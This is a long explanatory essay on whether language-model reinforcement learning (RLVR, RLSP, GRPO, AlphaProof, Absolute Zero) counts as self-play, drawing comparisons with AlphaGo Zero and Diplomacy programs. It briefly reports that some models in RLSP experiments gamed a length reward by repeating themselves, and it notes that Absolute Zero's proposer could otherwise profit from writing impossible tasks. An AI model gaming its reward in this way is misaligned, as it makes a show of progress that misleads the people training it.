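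AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 in a match. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to play previously unknown variants more often. Human beginners learn early about "ladders", long capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

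To compare self-play with learning from human games, the team trained a network of the same design to predict the KGS moves. This network played better than AlphaGo Zero at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. This is good evidence that imitation alone produces weaker play than self-play can. It doesn't show what happens when self-play starts after training on human games, because the imitating network never played itself.

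AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison. It used the same learning algorithm and network architecture as AlphaGo Zero but started from human data, and it had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days and 29 million games of training, beat Master 89–11. Their ratings of 5,185 and 4,858 imply a similar margin, with Zero winning roughly 87% of games. This result is consistent with Silver and colleagues' suggestion that expert data may impose a ceiling on systems trained from it. But Master also kept AlphaGo's hand-designed features and playouts, so its loss can't be attributed to the human games alone.

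AlphaZero, which followed within months, used almost the same algorithm for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and reached superhuman strength in all three. According to Zhang and colleagues, the one difference in self-play was that AlphaZero always generated games with its newest network, while AlphaGo Zero used its best network so far, which a new one had to beat before replacing it.

### Was AlphaGo Zero a blank slate?

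DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought this badly overstated. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes

$$\text{cognition}=f(a,r,k,e),$$

where $a$ stands for built-in algorithms, $r$ for built-in ways of representing things, $k$ for built-in knowledge and $e$ for experience. A true blank slate would set $r$ and $k$ to zero and reduce $a$ to something minimal, such as a rule for adjusting weights after a reward.

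AlphaGo Zero's programmers supplied the rules, the tree search and convolutional layers, which let a network recognise a pattern of stones wherever it appears on the board. They also supplied a procedure for exploiting the board's symmetries, but left it out for chess, where rotating the board changes the game. That choice required knowledge of both games. Many of the team had built the original AlphaGo, and Fan Hui co-wrote the AlphaGo Zero paper. Marcus points out that DeepMind's Atari program had no rules, game-specific representations or tree search, and he suspects that it would have failed at Go. If so, he argues, AlphaGo Zero is evidence for building in the right structure, not for doing without it.

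The natural reply is that rules and search are not examples of play. The rules of Go define which moves are legal and who has won, but not which moves are good. Someone could program them and a general tree search without having seen a well-played game. A record of 160,000 games, by contrast, contains strong players' judgements about which moves to make, and AlphaGo Zero had to learn without them. Marcus accepts that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero needed no library of human games.

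Both sides can therefore be right. AlphaGo Zero was trained without human data, but the paper's title, "Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge", goes further than the experiment supports. One weakness in the reply is that people who had spent years learning what worked in computer Go chose the architecture and the search, so some experience of the game may have entered through the design. Any such influence would be very small compared with that of 30 million labelled positions.

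Later programs removed more of what Marcus listed. Zhang and colleagues note that MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, works without predefined rules, although something outside the program still has to decide who won. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a program called QZero from scratch, with no human data and no search during training. After five months on seven graphics processors, it played at about AlphaGo's level. So Marcus was probably wrong if he meant that a program can't learn to play Go well without tree search. His broader claim still holds, because every learning algorithm has to favour some generalisations over others, and people choose which.

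### Speed and destination

Human data can help in two ways that are easy to confuse. It may only speed up learning, in which case a system without it would eventually learn the same things. Or it may change what the system ends up learning, so that more training without human data would not lead to the same result.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the rules fix the destination. For games like Go, where nothing is hidden and chance plays no part, Silver and colleagues write the value of a position $s$ under perfect play, from the viewpoint of the player to move, as

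$$v^*(s)=\begin{cases}z_T & \text{if the game is over,}\\[2pt]\max_a\,-v^*(f(s,a)) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $z_T$ is the final result and $f(s,a)$ is the position after move $a$. The minus sign is there because a position good for the next player is bad for the current one.

In a simple game, two players alternately remove one or two matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. An empty pile is worth −1 to the player whose turn it is, because the opponent has just won. One or two matches are worth +1, since the player can take them all. Three are worth −1, because either move leaves the opponent with one or two. Four are worth +1, because taking one leaves three. These values follow from the rules, so a thousand recorded games between people who always take two would not change them. The records might help a learner find the values sooner, or delay it if the players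 were bad enough.

A position has only one value under perfect play, but it can have several best moves. Two perfect Go programs could therefore play differently, and one could have a more human style. A human starting point could still influence that choice of moves at the end of training, but it couldn't affect the result against a perfect opponent.

Without human data, a program needs more experience. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos said in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) that AlphaGo Zero's roughly 5 million games were "vastly more" than Lee Sedol had played on the way to becoming a champion. Built-in knowledge can reduce the experience needed. David Wu's program KataGo also starts from random play, but some of its inputs describe Go-specific features, and *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) reports that these still speed up learning significantly.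 AlphaZero succeeded without them but used much more computation. Jang credits KataGo with cutting the computation for a strong self-taught Go program 40-fold, and says that a few thousand dollars of rented computing is now enough to build one.

Real training stops well short of perfect play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, though amateurs could beat that opponent. A program whose training stops early may still be influenced by its starting point. For instance, human games could have led Master to favour familiar openings over stronger ones, and 40 more days of self-play might or might not have undone that. A clean test would train two otherwise identical programs, one from random weights and one from human games, until neither improved.

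### Diplomacy, where the destination includes other people

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can support an attack by a neighbouring unit, including another player's, but this helps only if that unit was ordered to make exactly that attack on the same turn. In the "no-press" version the players can't talk, so they must infer one another's intentions from their moves. Although the final scores always add up to the same total, von Neumann's guarantee covers only two players, and in Diplomacy a player who never cooperates rarely wins.

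The early successes in Diplomacy relied on human data. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained a network on more than 150,000 human games and then improved it through self-play, the same order AlphaGo's training followed. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2021) combined human data with one-step lookahead search, and their program ranked in the top 2% of players on a popular Diplomacy website.

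Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, then removed the human data and trained a program, DORA, only on games against itself. DORA became superhuman in a two-player variant, France against Austria, as the theory suggested it might. In the seven-player game, a program built on human data did extremely badly when it played with six copies of DORA, and a single DORA underperformed when it played with six programs built on human data.

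Six copies of DORA badly beat a human-like opponent, but a single copy did not do well among human-like opponents. These results don't fit an agent that is simply weak or simply strong. DORA had probably settled on conventions that work when everyone shares them. It was like the driver who has learned to keep left, except that Diplomacy has countless such conventions and people use only a few of them.

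### Keeping self-play close to human play

One might expect that starting from human games, as AlphaGo did, would solve the problem. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, found that it doesn't. Programs that began from human data and then trained by ordinary self-play drifted away from human moves. The team instead kept a fixed imitation of human players, $\tau$, in the objective throughout self-play. Each player $i$ maximises

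$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected score and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other players' strategies. The second term penalises strategies that differ from the human one, and $\lambda_i$ sets how much.

The planner works out each turn's strategy over many rounds. In the later rounds, the probability of a move $a$ with estimated score $Q(a)$ is nearly proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$. Suppose people choose a familiar move 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, and the planner estimates their scores at 0.20 and 0.25. With $\lambda=0.1$, the familiar move keeps a probability of about 85%. With $\lambda=0.01$, it falls to about 6%. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the planner therefore shifts from roughly matching what people do to favoring the move with the highest estimated score.

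The program, Diplodocus, modelled the players as a mixture of types with different values of $\lambda$, because some people stick to habit more than others, and then chose its own moves with a low value. It could therefore predict human-like behaviour from the others without copying human mistakes itself. The team trained two versions, Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low, which differ in the smaller of the two values of $\lambda$ used in training.

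The test was a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six anonymous humans, who knew that a program was present but not which player it was. The organisers paid people by the hour, not by result, to discourage collusion. Four programs played 50 games each. The team also ran games among programs alone, adding a fifth, DNVI, which used human data only as a starting point. In both settings, a player who did as well as the others would average about 14%.

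| Program | Use of human data | Average score among programs | Average score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty throughout self-play | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty throughout self-play | 29% | 26% |
| BRBot | Trained against imitations of people | 18% | 23% |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% | Did not take part |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |

Diplodocus-High ranked first and Diplodocus-Low third among the 43 participants with at least five games, using ratings that adjust for opponents and starting positions. DORA ranked 32nd. Three expert players also judged the games without knowing which program was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, and each named a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

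Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the error margins are wide, about four percentage points for the Diplodocus scores, so the tournament doesn't establish that Diplodocus is better than the best humans or even than BRBot. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 games too early. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much harder to attribute to these problems. The games among programs, where the error margins are about one point, also distinguish Diplodocus from BRBot.

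DNVI's result bears most directly on whether human data only speeds up training or also changes where it ends up. DNVI had the same network architecture as Diplodocus and learned from human games before it played itself, yet it scored only two points more than DORA, which had never seen a human game. Ordinary self-play had removed most of the benefit of the human data. Human data changed where training ended up only when it stayed in the objective, as it did for Diplodocus. Diplodocus still counts as self-play under the structural test, since versions of the learner fill all seven seats in training, but human data shapes every move it learns from.

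In Diplomacy, the right way to play depends on who the other players are, and a program can't learn this from self-play alone. This matters less in six-player poker, where players have little reason to cooperate and self-play has worked. Some researchers have also tried to train programs to cooperate with people without using any human data in the training. Bakhtin and colleagues reported that, as of 2022, these methods had worked in simplified settings but had not matched human performance in large cooperative games.

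## Whether training on human-written problems is self-play

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is harder to classify than Diplodocus because the model works alone. Some people call it self-play because of how the model improves, while others reject the name because the model has no opponent.

### The case for the name

The argument starts from the fact that the model writes the solutions it learns from, so its training material gets better as it does.

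The model then learns from the attempts that succeed. Even if only one attempt in sixteen succeeds, training can reinforce the reasoning that led to the answer. A developer can also remove the failed approaches from a successful attempt and train a model on the edited version. The next model may then go straight to a step that the earlier one found only after several failed approaches.

The last premise is that each model gives the next one a better starting point. In January 2025, soon after OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, a version of this argument circulated about o3 and its predecessor, o1. According to this version, much of the point of o1 was to generate training data, since every problem it solved could become an example for o3. A model that reasons at length can match a far larger model that answers immediately, so its long solutions resemble data from a model that nobody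 has built yet. Training on them gives the next model some of that ability without long reasoning, and it can then reason at length from a better start.

AlphaGo Zero improved in much the same way, with its search and its network alternately improving each other. DeepSeek's training process for R1 included one round of a similar cycle, in which one model's checked solutions became training data for the next.

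The argument about o1 and o3 relied on guesses about OpenAI's plans, because OpenAI had not published how it trained either model. It also came with the caveat that, until the gains carried over to very different tasks, this kind of training might raise benchmark scores once and then stop helping.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't show that RLVR is self-play. DeepMind's Atari program also learned from its own attempts, without any opponent. Passing gains on to a successor is bootstrapping, which can happen with or without an opponent. The premises do establish that RLVR shares an important feature with AlphaGo Zero, in that both train a model on the results of its own search. Calling RLVR self-play would also require an argument that the opponent in Go was incidental.

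### RLSP, a recipe that took the name

In *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025) propose a method they call "Reinforcement Learning via Self-Play", or RLSP. They explain in a footnote that the name comes from AlphaZero's self-play and from a saying attributed to Albert Einstein, that play is the highest form of research.

RLSP begins, where possible, with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations of reasoning, from people or from other models. It then applies reinforcement learning with a reward that has two parts. For a problem $q$ and an answer $o$,

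$$\mathcal{R}(q,o)=\alpha\,\mathbb{1}[\text{Ver}(q,o)=\text{True}]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{R}_{\text{ex}}(q,o).$$

The first part is the usual correctness reward from a verifier. The second, the exploration reward, does not depend on correctness and encourages the model to try more. Its simplest form is $-C/|o|$, where $|o|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $C$ is a constant, so longer answers receive a smaller penalty. Ye and colleagues set $\alpha=0.8$.

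With $C=100$, for example, a correct answer earns $0.8-0.1=0.70$ if it is 200 tokens long and 0.78 if it is 1,000 tokens long. Wrong answers of the same lengths earn −0.10 and −0.02. Correctness affects the reward much more than length does, but when every attempt at a problem fails, the longer attempts still score better, which gives the model something to learn from. The extra reward also offsets the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which discourages long answers because it adds up over every token. Some models increased their length reward by repeating themselves. In other experiments, Ye and colleagues instead had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade each answer's effort and creativity.

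Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the two main models used to test RLSP, scored 50.6% on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. Fine-tuning on solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, another company's reasoning model, raised its score to 70.2%, and reinforcement learning on human-written problems raised it to 73.4%. Imitating a stronger model accounted for 19.6 of the 22.8 points gained, and the reinforcement learning stage, which gives RLSP its name, accounted for the other 3.2.

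The larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, had no demonstrations at this stage. Reinforcement learning on 918 AIME problems from 1983 to 2003 raised its score on the 2024 exam from 13.3% to 23.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 81.6% to 83.2%.

Ye and colleagues also compare RLSP with majority voting, in which a model answers many times and submits its most common answer. Using a similar number of tokens, the original Llama model scored 61.8% with voting, compared with 73.4% for RLSP. But the fine-tuned model had already reached 70.2% before reinforcement learning, so this comparison mostly shows the value of the demonstrations.

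Ye and colleagues' better evidence concerns the models' behaviour. When they rewarded only correctness, Llama's answers didn't grow longer, and a smaller Qwen model's answers grew longer in mathematics but not in programming. With an exploration reward, all the models they tried began to backtrack and check their work. They acknowledge that pretraining text already contains backtracking and checking, though less often than plain step-by-step reasoning.

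Ye and colleagues call this self-play because the reward pushes the model to write reasoning that its training data doesn't contain and then to learn from it. That is the first premise of the general argument, and nothing in RLSP goes beyond it. RLSP has no second role that sets the problems. GPT-4o influences the reward in some runs, but it isn't a version of the learner and doesn't change as the learner does. Ye and colleagues suggest that a frontier model could act as its own judge. A version of the learner would then influence part of the reward, but the problems would still come from the dataset.

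The RLSP paper says that RLSP can in principle keep improving a model "as long as there are sufficiently diverse new problems to solve". A Go program that plays itself doesn't need an outside source of new problems, because its opponent's moves create them.

### What an opponent supplies

The main reason not to call RLVR self-play is that its dataset $D$ of problems and answers doesn't change in response to anything the model does. In a podcast interview quoted in Amplify Partners' *self play and autocurricula in the age of agents*, Andrej Karpathy said that "there's no equivalent of self-play in LLMs" and asked why one language model couldn't write ever harder problems for another to solve. He sees a role that sets problems as the missing piece.

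In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) also treat self-play as an alternative to RLVR in which models generate the problems they solve. But they describe Absolute Zero, one such system, as "effectively RLVR" on the problems its proposer creates. On their reading, the two methods can be the same except for the source of $D$.

The source of $D$ matters because a fixed set of problems wears out. R1-Zero's training sampled 16 answers to each problem and learned only when some were right and some wrong. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed group is

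$$1-p^{16}-(1-p)^{16}.$$

At $p=0.5$ a mixed group is almost certain. At $p=0.99$ the chance is about 15%, and at $p=0.999$ it is under 2%. The better the model gets at its problems, the less often they teach it anything. A Go program that plays an equally strong copy of itself wins about half its games whether it is a beginner or superhuman, so the results of its games stay informative. (Chess is less favourable, since strong players of equal skill often draw.)

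In RLVR, people can raise the difficulty by hand, which is part of what an improving opponent does in self-play. Ye and colleagues removed the training problems that their fine-tuned Llama model could already solve, and they gave the larger Qwen model AIME problems because it had nearly exhausted the easier set. A developer could automate this with a filter that skips easy problems, and the learner's progress would then affect which problems it gets next. But a filter can only choose from existing problems, and the learner will eventually find even the hardest of them easy.

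Training on human-written problems also differs from self-play in that the correct answer is fixed. In Go self-play, a trick that beat last month's version of the model may fail against this month's, because the new version replies differently. If the stored answer to a geometry problem is 141, an answer of 141 earns the full reward at every stage of training.

The absence of an opponent changes what training can achieve, and it also has the advantage of preventing one kind of failure. The rock-paper-scissors player could beat its predecessor forever without getting any better, because each version was judged only against the one before. A model trained by RLVR can't cycle in this way. If it solves more of a fixed set of problems than it did last week, it has improved on those problems, provided that the verifier is sound.

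Dealing with the consequences of one's own earlier steps is too broad a test for self-play, because every task with more than one step would pass it, including solitaire. Someone who favours the label could defend it on this basis by calling the model's earlier steps its opponent, since the model has to deal with the consequences of each line of algebra it writes and sometimes stops to challenge one. The problem statement would then be like the opening position in Go, which people also supplied.

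The reply is stronger if a developer splits the reasoning between two roles. *SPADE* (2026), a paper on training models in generated environments, includes ReMA in its review of earlier work on self-play. In ReMA, one agent plans how to approach a problem, another carries out the steps, and the two train together. The planner's output changes the situation the other agent faces, and each agent's success depends on the other. Whether ReMA is self-play depends on whether the two agents are versions of one learner, as it did for Alice and Bob.

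### Noam Brown's comparison with AlphaGo

The best-known argument against calling training on human-written problems self-play comes from Noam Brown, who built poker and Diplomacy programs before joining OpenAI and contributing to o1. In Latent Space's June 2025 interview with Brown, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, an interviewer cited AlphaZero and R1-Zero as evidence that self-play works better than human guidance. Brown replied that language models were at a different stage from the Go programs.

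| Stage | AlphaGo | Language models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human data | Records of human Go games | Internet text |
| Heavy computation when answering | Tree search | Long reasoning before the answer |
| Self-play | Games against itself | Missing |

Brown said of the last stage, "We don't have that right now." *Multi-Agent AI* (2025), a set of notes on a lecture he gave at Berkeley that October, includes the same comparison, with the last stage still missing.

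Brown's objection is that language models do not become stronger by interacting with copies of themselves. Brown does not object to the use of human data, and credits AlphaGo with self-play even though it began with human games.

The three stages simplify AlphaGo's history. Its builders first trained a network through self-play and then used tree search in its matches, so the last two stages happened in the reverse order. The scheme also has no obvious place for RLVR. Brown's second stage covers the long reasoning that a model does when it answers, but models learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning on their own attempts. Someone who wants to call RLVR self-play could argue that Brown should have put it in the last stage, but that would require treating a solitary attempt at a problem as equivalent to a game.

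Brown also gave a reason to expect the last stage to be difficult. In two-player zero-sum games such as Go, self-play converges to a minimax equilibrium, which is what a Go player wants, though only some self-play methods strictly guarantee this. Mathematics has no such target. A model rewarded for stumping another can generate problems such as multiplying two 30-digit numbers, which are hard for the other model but teach it little of interest.

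By 2026 Brown had shifted emphasis but had not withdrawn the earlier verdict. In an interview published as The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, Brown discussed human data separately from self-play. Brown said that AlphaZero had done better without human games, but that learning from scratch worked poorly in the video game StarCraft and that knowledge from human text had been extremely important for language models. Brown thought language models could in theory do without that knowledge one day, but considered this unlikely and not worth pursuing for the foreseeable future.

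In September 2026, Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, interviewed Brown about a system of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. 程 (2026) published the conversation in Chinese in *OpenAI推理之父最新访谈！数学只是多智能体时代的开胃菜*. Brown said that self-play gave AlphaZero an unlimited curriculum because it always faced an opponent of equal strength. In language-model training, at least as companies have publicly described it, developers give the model problems, and a model that can solve a problem in a second learns nothing from it. Brown saw this as a possible reason why language models might not surpass human ability as quickly as the Go programs did, but added that OpenAI had not run into this limit and that there were probably ways around it.

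The gap in the table has therefore led to a prediction about where progress could slow. The Navier–Stokes result is evidence that the slowdown had not yet begun. Patel guessed that the model had trained on much easier problems with checkable answers and had never attempted anything so ambitious in training, and Brown did not dispute this. If Patel was right, the model showed the kind of transfer that the caveat about o1 and o3 called for, though from easier to harder mathematics and not to a different field.

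### Does GRPO make a model compete with itself?

GRPO, the method that trained R1-Zero, scores each answer against the model's other answers to the same problem. This resembles self-competition, because the same answer scores higher when the others fail, and the answers it is compared with get better as the model improves.

The alternative is that the group average is only a baseline subtracted from an outside reward. A short calculation supports this reading. Leave aside the division by the standard deviation for a moment. Write $r_i$ for the reward of answer $i$, $\bar r$ for the average over all $G$ answers, and $\bar r_{-i}$ for the average over the others. Then

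$$r_i-\bar r=\frac{G-1}{G}\,\big(r_i-\bar r_{-i}\big).$$

The model samples its answers independently, so $\bar r_{-i}$ doesn't depend on answer $i$. Subtracting such a quantity has no effect on the average update, because for any constant $b$

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The remaining update is the ordinary one towards a higher chance of a correct answer, multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, which is 15/16 for R1-Zero. The comparison reduces the noise in the update without changing the goal.

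Dividing by the standard deviation does alter something. With right-or-wrong rewards and a large group, the average update for a problem with success rate $p$ becomes $\nabla p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems. But this is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which rises whenever $p$ does. On each problem, the model is still climbing towards being right every time. (GRPO's limits on the size of an update complicate the algebra but don't turn the other answers into opponents.)

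For right-or-wrong problems, even a real contest would make little difference. Suppose the learner earned 1 for solving a problem that a frozen copy of itself failed, −1 for the reverse and 0 for a tie. If the copy's success rate is $q$, the learner's average reward is

$$p(1-q)-(1-p)q=p-q,$$

and since $q$ is fixed, raising $p$ is the only way to increase it. The contest and the plain reward push the model in the same direction.

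Self-competition changes the learner's objective, unlike subtracting a baseline, and this can change which strategy is best when results differ by amount. Suppose a delivery planner's earlier route takes 100 minutes. One new strategy always takes 99 minutes, and another takes 80 or 110 with equal chance, for an average of 95. A planner rewarded only for beating its earlier route should choose the first strategy, which wins every time, while the second wins half the time. Subtracting a baseline of 100 minutes from each result would still favor the second strategy, which saves an average of 5 minutes, compared with 1 for the first.

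When two beginners play Go badly, one of them still wins, and a learning program gets a signal from the result. By contrast, when a model gives 16 wrong answers to a problem, GRPO has nothing to reward. The verifier determines which answers succeed, and the other answers only help set the size of the update, so "baseline" is the more accurate word for what the group contributes. *RL for LLMs*, a set of Stanford lecture slides (Brown, 2026), describes R1-Zero simply as GRPO scaled up. Even if the answers are seen as competing with one another, GRPO would be self-competition and not self-play, because no answer changes the problem that another answer faces.

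### AlphaProof kept AlphaZero's method and lost the opponent

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems, is a borderline case because it uses the training method of AlphaZero, a program that everyone agrees learned by self-play. AlphaProof works in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-length overview, describes one language model that translates ordinary mathematical problems into Lean and another model, the solver, that is pretrained and fine-tuned on mathematics and code, then trained by AlphaZero's method. For the solver, a position is the facts proved so far and the current goal, a move is a step of a proof, and the reward is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise.

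The problems were translated because a solver needs far more practice than existing formal problems could provide. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that the translation produced 80 million formal problems. Google DeepMind has said that about one million problems in ordinary language went into the translator, so each yielded about 80 formal statements on average. Some of these are bound to be mistranslations, so the system practised on some problems that nobody had intended to write. Such problems can still be useful, because Lean checks a proof against the formal statement, even if that statement differs from the original problem.

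AlphaProof can keep learning while it works on an especially hard problem. It generates variants of the problem and runs a new round of reinforcement learning only on these and the original problem. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. Together with a separate geometry system, it reached the silver-medal standard.

Still, AlphaProof fails the structural test. Lean doesn't try to win, and it applies the same rules however strong the solver becomes. AlphaProof took its cycle of search and learning from AlphaZero, and Kemmerling and colleagues suspected some researchers of confusing that cycle with self-play. The variants bring AlphaProof closer to self-play because a machine determines some of the problems the solver works on, but they would count only if a version of the solver wrote them and that version changed as the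 solver did.

The cycle separates AlphaProof from R1-Zero. In notes to his interview with Eric Jang, Dwarkesh Patel writes that ordinary reinforcement learning has to work out which of perhaps 100,000 tokens led to the right answer, while AlphaGo's search suggests a better choice at every move. A system can therefore learn much as AlphaZero does and still have no opponent. R1-Zero, which people compare to AlphaZero more often because of its name, has neither an opponent nor search.

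David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, offer "experience" as a different word for what these systems share. In their 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that AI is moving from learning mainly from human data to learning mainly from experience, meaning data that a system generates by acting in an environment and observing the result. One of their early examples is AlphaProof, which by their count started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated about 100 million of its own.

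The ratio of a thousand machine proofs to each human proof measures only volume. Many of the machine proofs are of statements derived from the same human problem, and a model can learn more from one theorem that took a mathematician years than from a thousand routine exercises. The ratio does show that most of the proofs AlphaProof learned from were its own, which is the claim Silver and Sutton need to support.

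"Experience" fits the three premises about o1 and o3 much better than "self-play" does. It covers AlphaProof, R1-Zero and the Atari program without implying that any of them had an opponent or that people contributed nothing. Silver wants to go further than AlphaProof did and remove human data. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker (en dit is zijn oplossing)*, his new company, Ineffable Intelligence, has raised $1.1 billion to build a system that discovers knowledge by trial and error without first working through billions of examples. A system could do this with or without self-play.

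### Self-play with human problems and human judges

Replacing R1-Zero's human-written problems with machine-made ones would not make its training self-play. Programs generated some of its logic puzzles, and the model solved them alone, for a fixed reward, just as it solved the olympiad questions.

Human data can also be central to training that does pass the test. *SPADE* counts SPIN, a method from 2024, as self-play. SPIN trains a model to tell human demonstrations apart from answers written by an earlier version of itself. As the model improves, its answers get closer to the human ones, and once the two are indistinguishable, it has nothing left to learn. The earlier version acts as a kind of opponent, but the human demonstrations set the target and limit how far the model can improve. *SPADE* also mentions debate, a proposal for supervising AI in which two copies of a model argue opposite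 sides of a question and a person's decision about which one won determines the reward.

| Training | Another role changes situations | Another role changes reward | Version of the learner fills it | Main human input at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero on olympiad problems | No | No | No other role | Problems and answers |
| R1-Zero on program-generated puzzles | No | No | No other role | The generating program |
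| AlphaProof | No | No | No other role | The problems before translation |
| SPIN | Yes, by writing the answers to tell apart | Yes | Yes, an earlier one | Demonstrations |
| Debate | Yes, through its arguments | Yes | Yes | Questions and verdicts |

The most important current case may be how OpenAI now trains some of its models to work with other agents, which Brown has described without calling it self-play. In his account, reported in Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* (October 2026), the model sometimes shares an environment with other agents, has tools for messaging them, and learns to achieve objectives together with them. A message from another agent changes the situation the learner faces, and the other agents' work affects whether the group succeeds.

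OpenAI has not said in detail what the other agents are. If they are copies of the learner that improve along with it, this training meets all three conditions, even though the agents cooperate and people may have written all the problems. A model would then be doing self-play if it practised on an olympiad question with copies of itself, but not if it practised on the same question alone.

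## Models that write the problems they train on

A model that practises alone can also take on a second role by writing its own problems. Absolute Zero, a 2025 method, trains one language model both to propose problems and to solve them. Zhao and colleagues describe it as self-play with "zero data", which implies a loop with two roles that doesn't depend on people. That describes the roles well, but "zero data" is true of only one stage of training.

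### One round of Absolute Zero

Each task has three parts: a Python program, an input, and the output that the program gives for that input. A round of training runs as follows:

1. The training code picks a type of task and shows the model several of its own earlier tasks, with an instruction to write something different.
2. As proposer, the model writes a program and an input.
3. Python runs the program. The task survives if the program returns a value without an error, avoids a list of risky packages and gives the same output on two separate runs. That output becomes the stored answer.
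4. As solver, the same model sees part of the task and has to supply the rest.
5. Python checks the solver's answers, and a single update changes the shared weights for both roles.

Suppose the proposer writes a program that squares a number and adds up the digits of the result, with 37 as the input. Since 37² is 1,369, Python returns 19. In a deduction task, the solver sees the program and 37 and has to work out 19. In an abduction task, it sees the program and 19 and has to find an input that fits. Python accepts 17 as well as 37, because 17² is 289 and those digits also add up to 19. An induction task reuses a program from an earlier task. The proposer writes new inputs and a short description, and the solver sees the description and half of the input-output pairs and has to write a program that also produces the right outputs for the other half.

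The proposer can write a program whose output it couldn't have predicted, and running it in Python gives the answer to the proposer's question. A model that generated both questions and answers from memory would have no source of correct answers outside its own weights.

### What each role earns

The solver attempts each new task several times. Write $\bar r$ for the share of attempts that succeed, $y$ for an answer and $y^*$ for the correct one. The rewards are

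$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad r_{\text{solve}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y=y^*,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In training, a wrong but well-formatted response scores −0.5 and a badly formatted one scores −1. With eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 0 if none or all succeed, 0.875 if one succeeds, and 0.75 if two succeed.

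It looks as if the proposer should aim for exactly one success in eight, but it can't choose the count. It can only write a task that the solver gets right with some probability $p$. The average of $1-\bar r$ is $1-p$. The one correction is for the case where all eight attempts fail, which $1-\bar r$ would value at 1 and Absolute Zero values at 0. The expected reward is therefore

$$(1-p)-(1-p)^8,$$

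which is highest at $p\approx0.26$. The proposer does best with tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. When the solver improves at some kind of task, the reward for that kind falls, and the proposer has to write something harder.

The treatment of impossible tasks also changes the kind of game the two roles play. Apart from format penalties, the average rewards of the two roles add up to 1 when the solver succeeds some of the time, so their interests are directly opposed. If the proposer always received $1-\bar r$, the total would be 1 for every task, and the game would be equivalent to a zero-sum one. The proposer's best strategy would then be to write impossible tasks. Zhao and colleagues prevent this by giving the proposer no reward for them, but that puts the game outside the class that von Neumann's theorem covers, as was also the case with Alice and Bob.

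Absolute Zero meets all three conditions of the structural test. The proposer determines which problem the solver works on and how much reward the solver can get, and both roles use the same weights.

### How it compares with human-written problems

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on three programming benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, then averaged the scores for the two subjects. The models below are all based on Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-7B has a plain version and a "coder" version specialised for programming.

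| Starting model | Further training | Curated problems used | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | None | 39.8 |
| Plain | Absolute Zero | None | 46.8 |
| Plain | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000, mathematics | 48.6 |
| Coder | None | None | 40.2 |
| Coder | Absolute Zero | None | 50.4 |
| Coder | AceCoder | 22,000, programming | 44.3 |
| Coder | PRIME-Zero | 484,000, both subjects | 41.5 |

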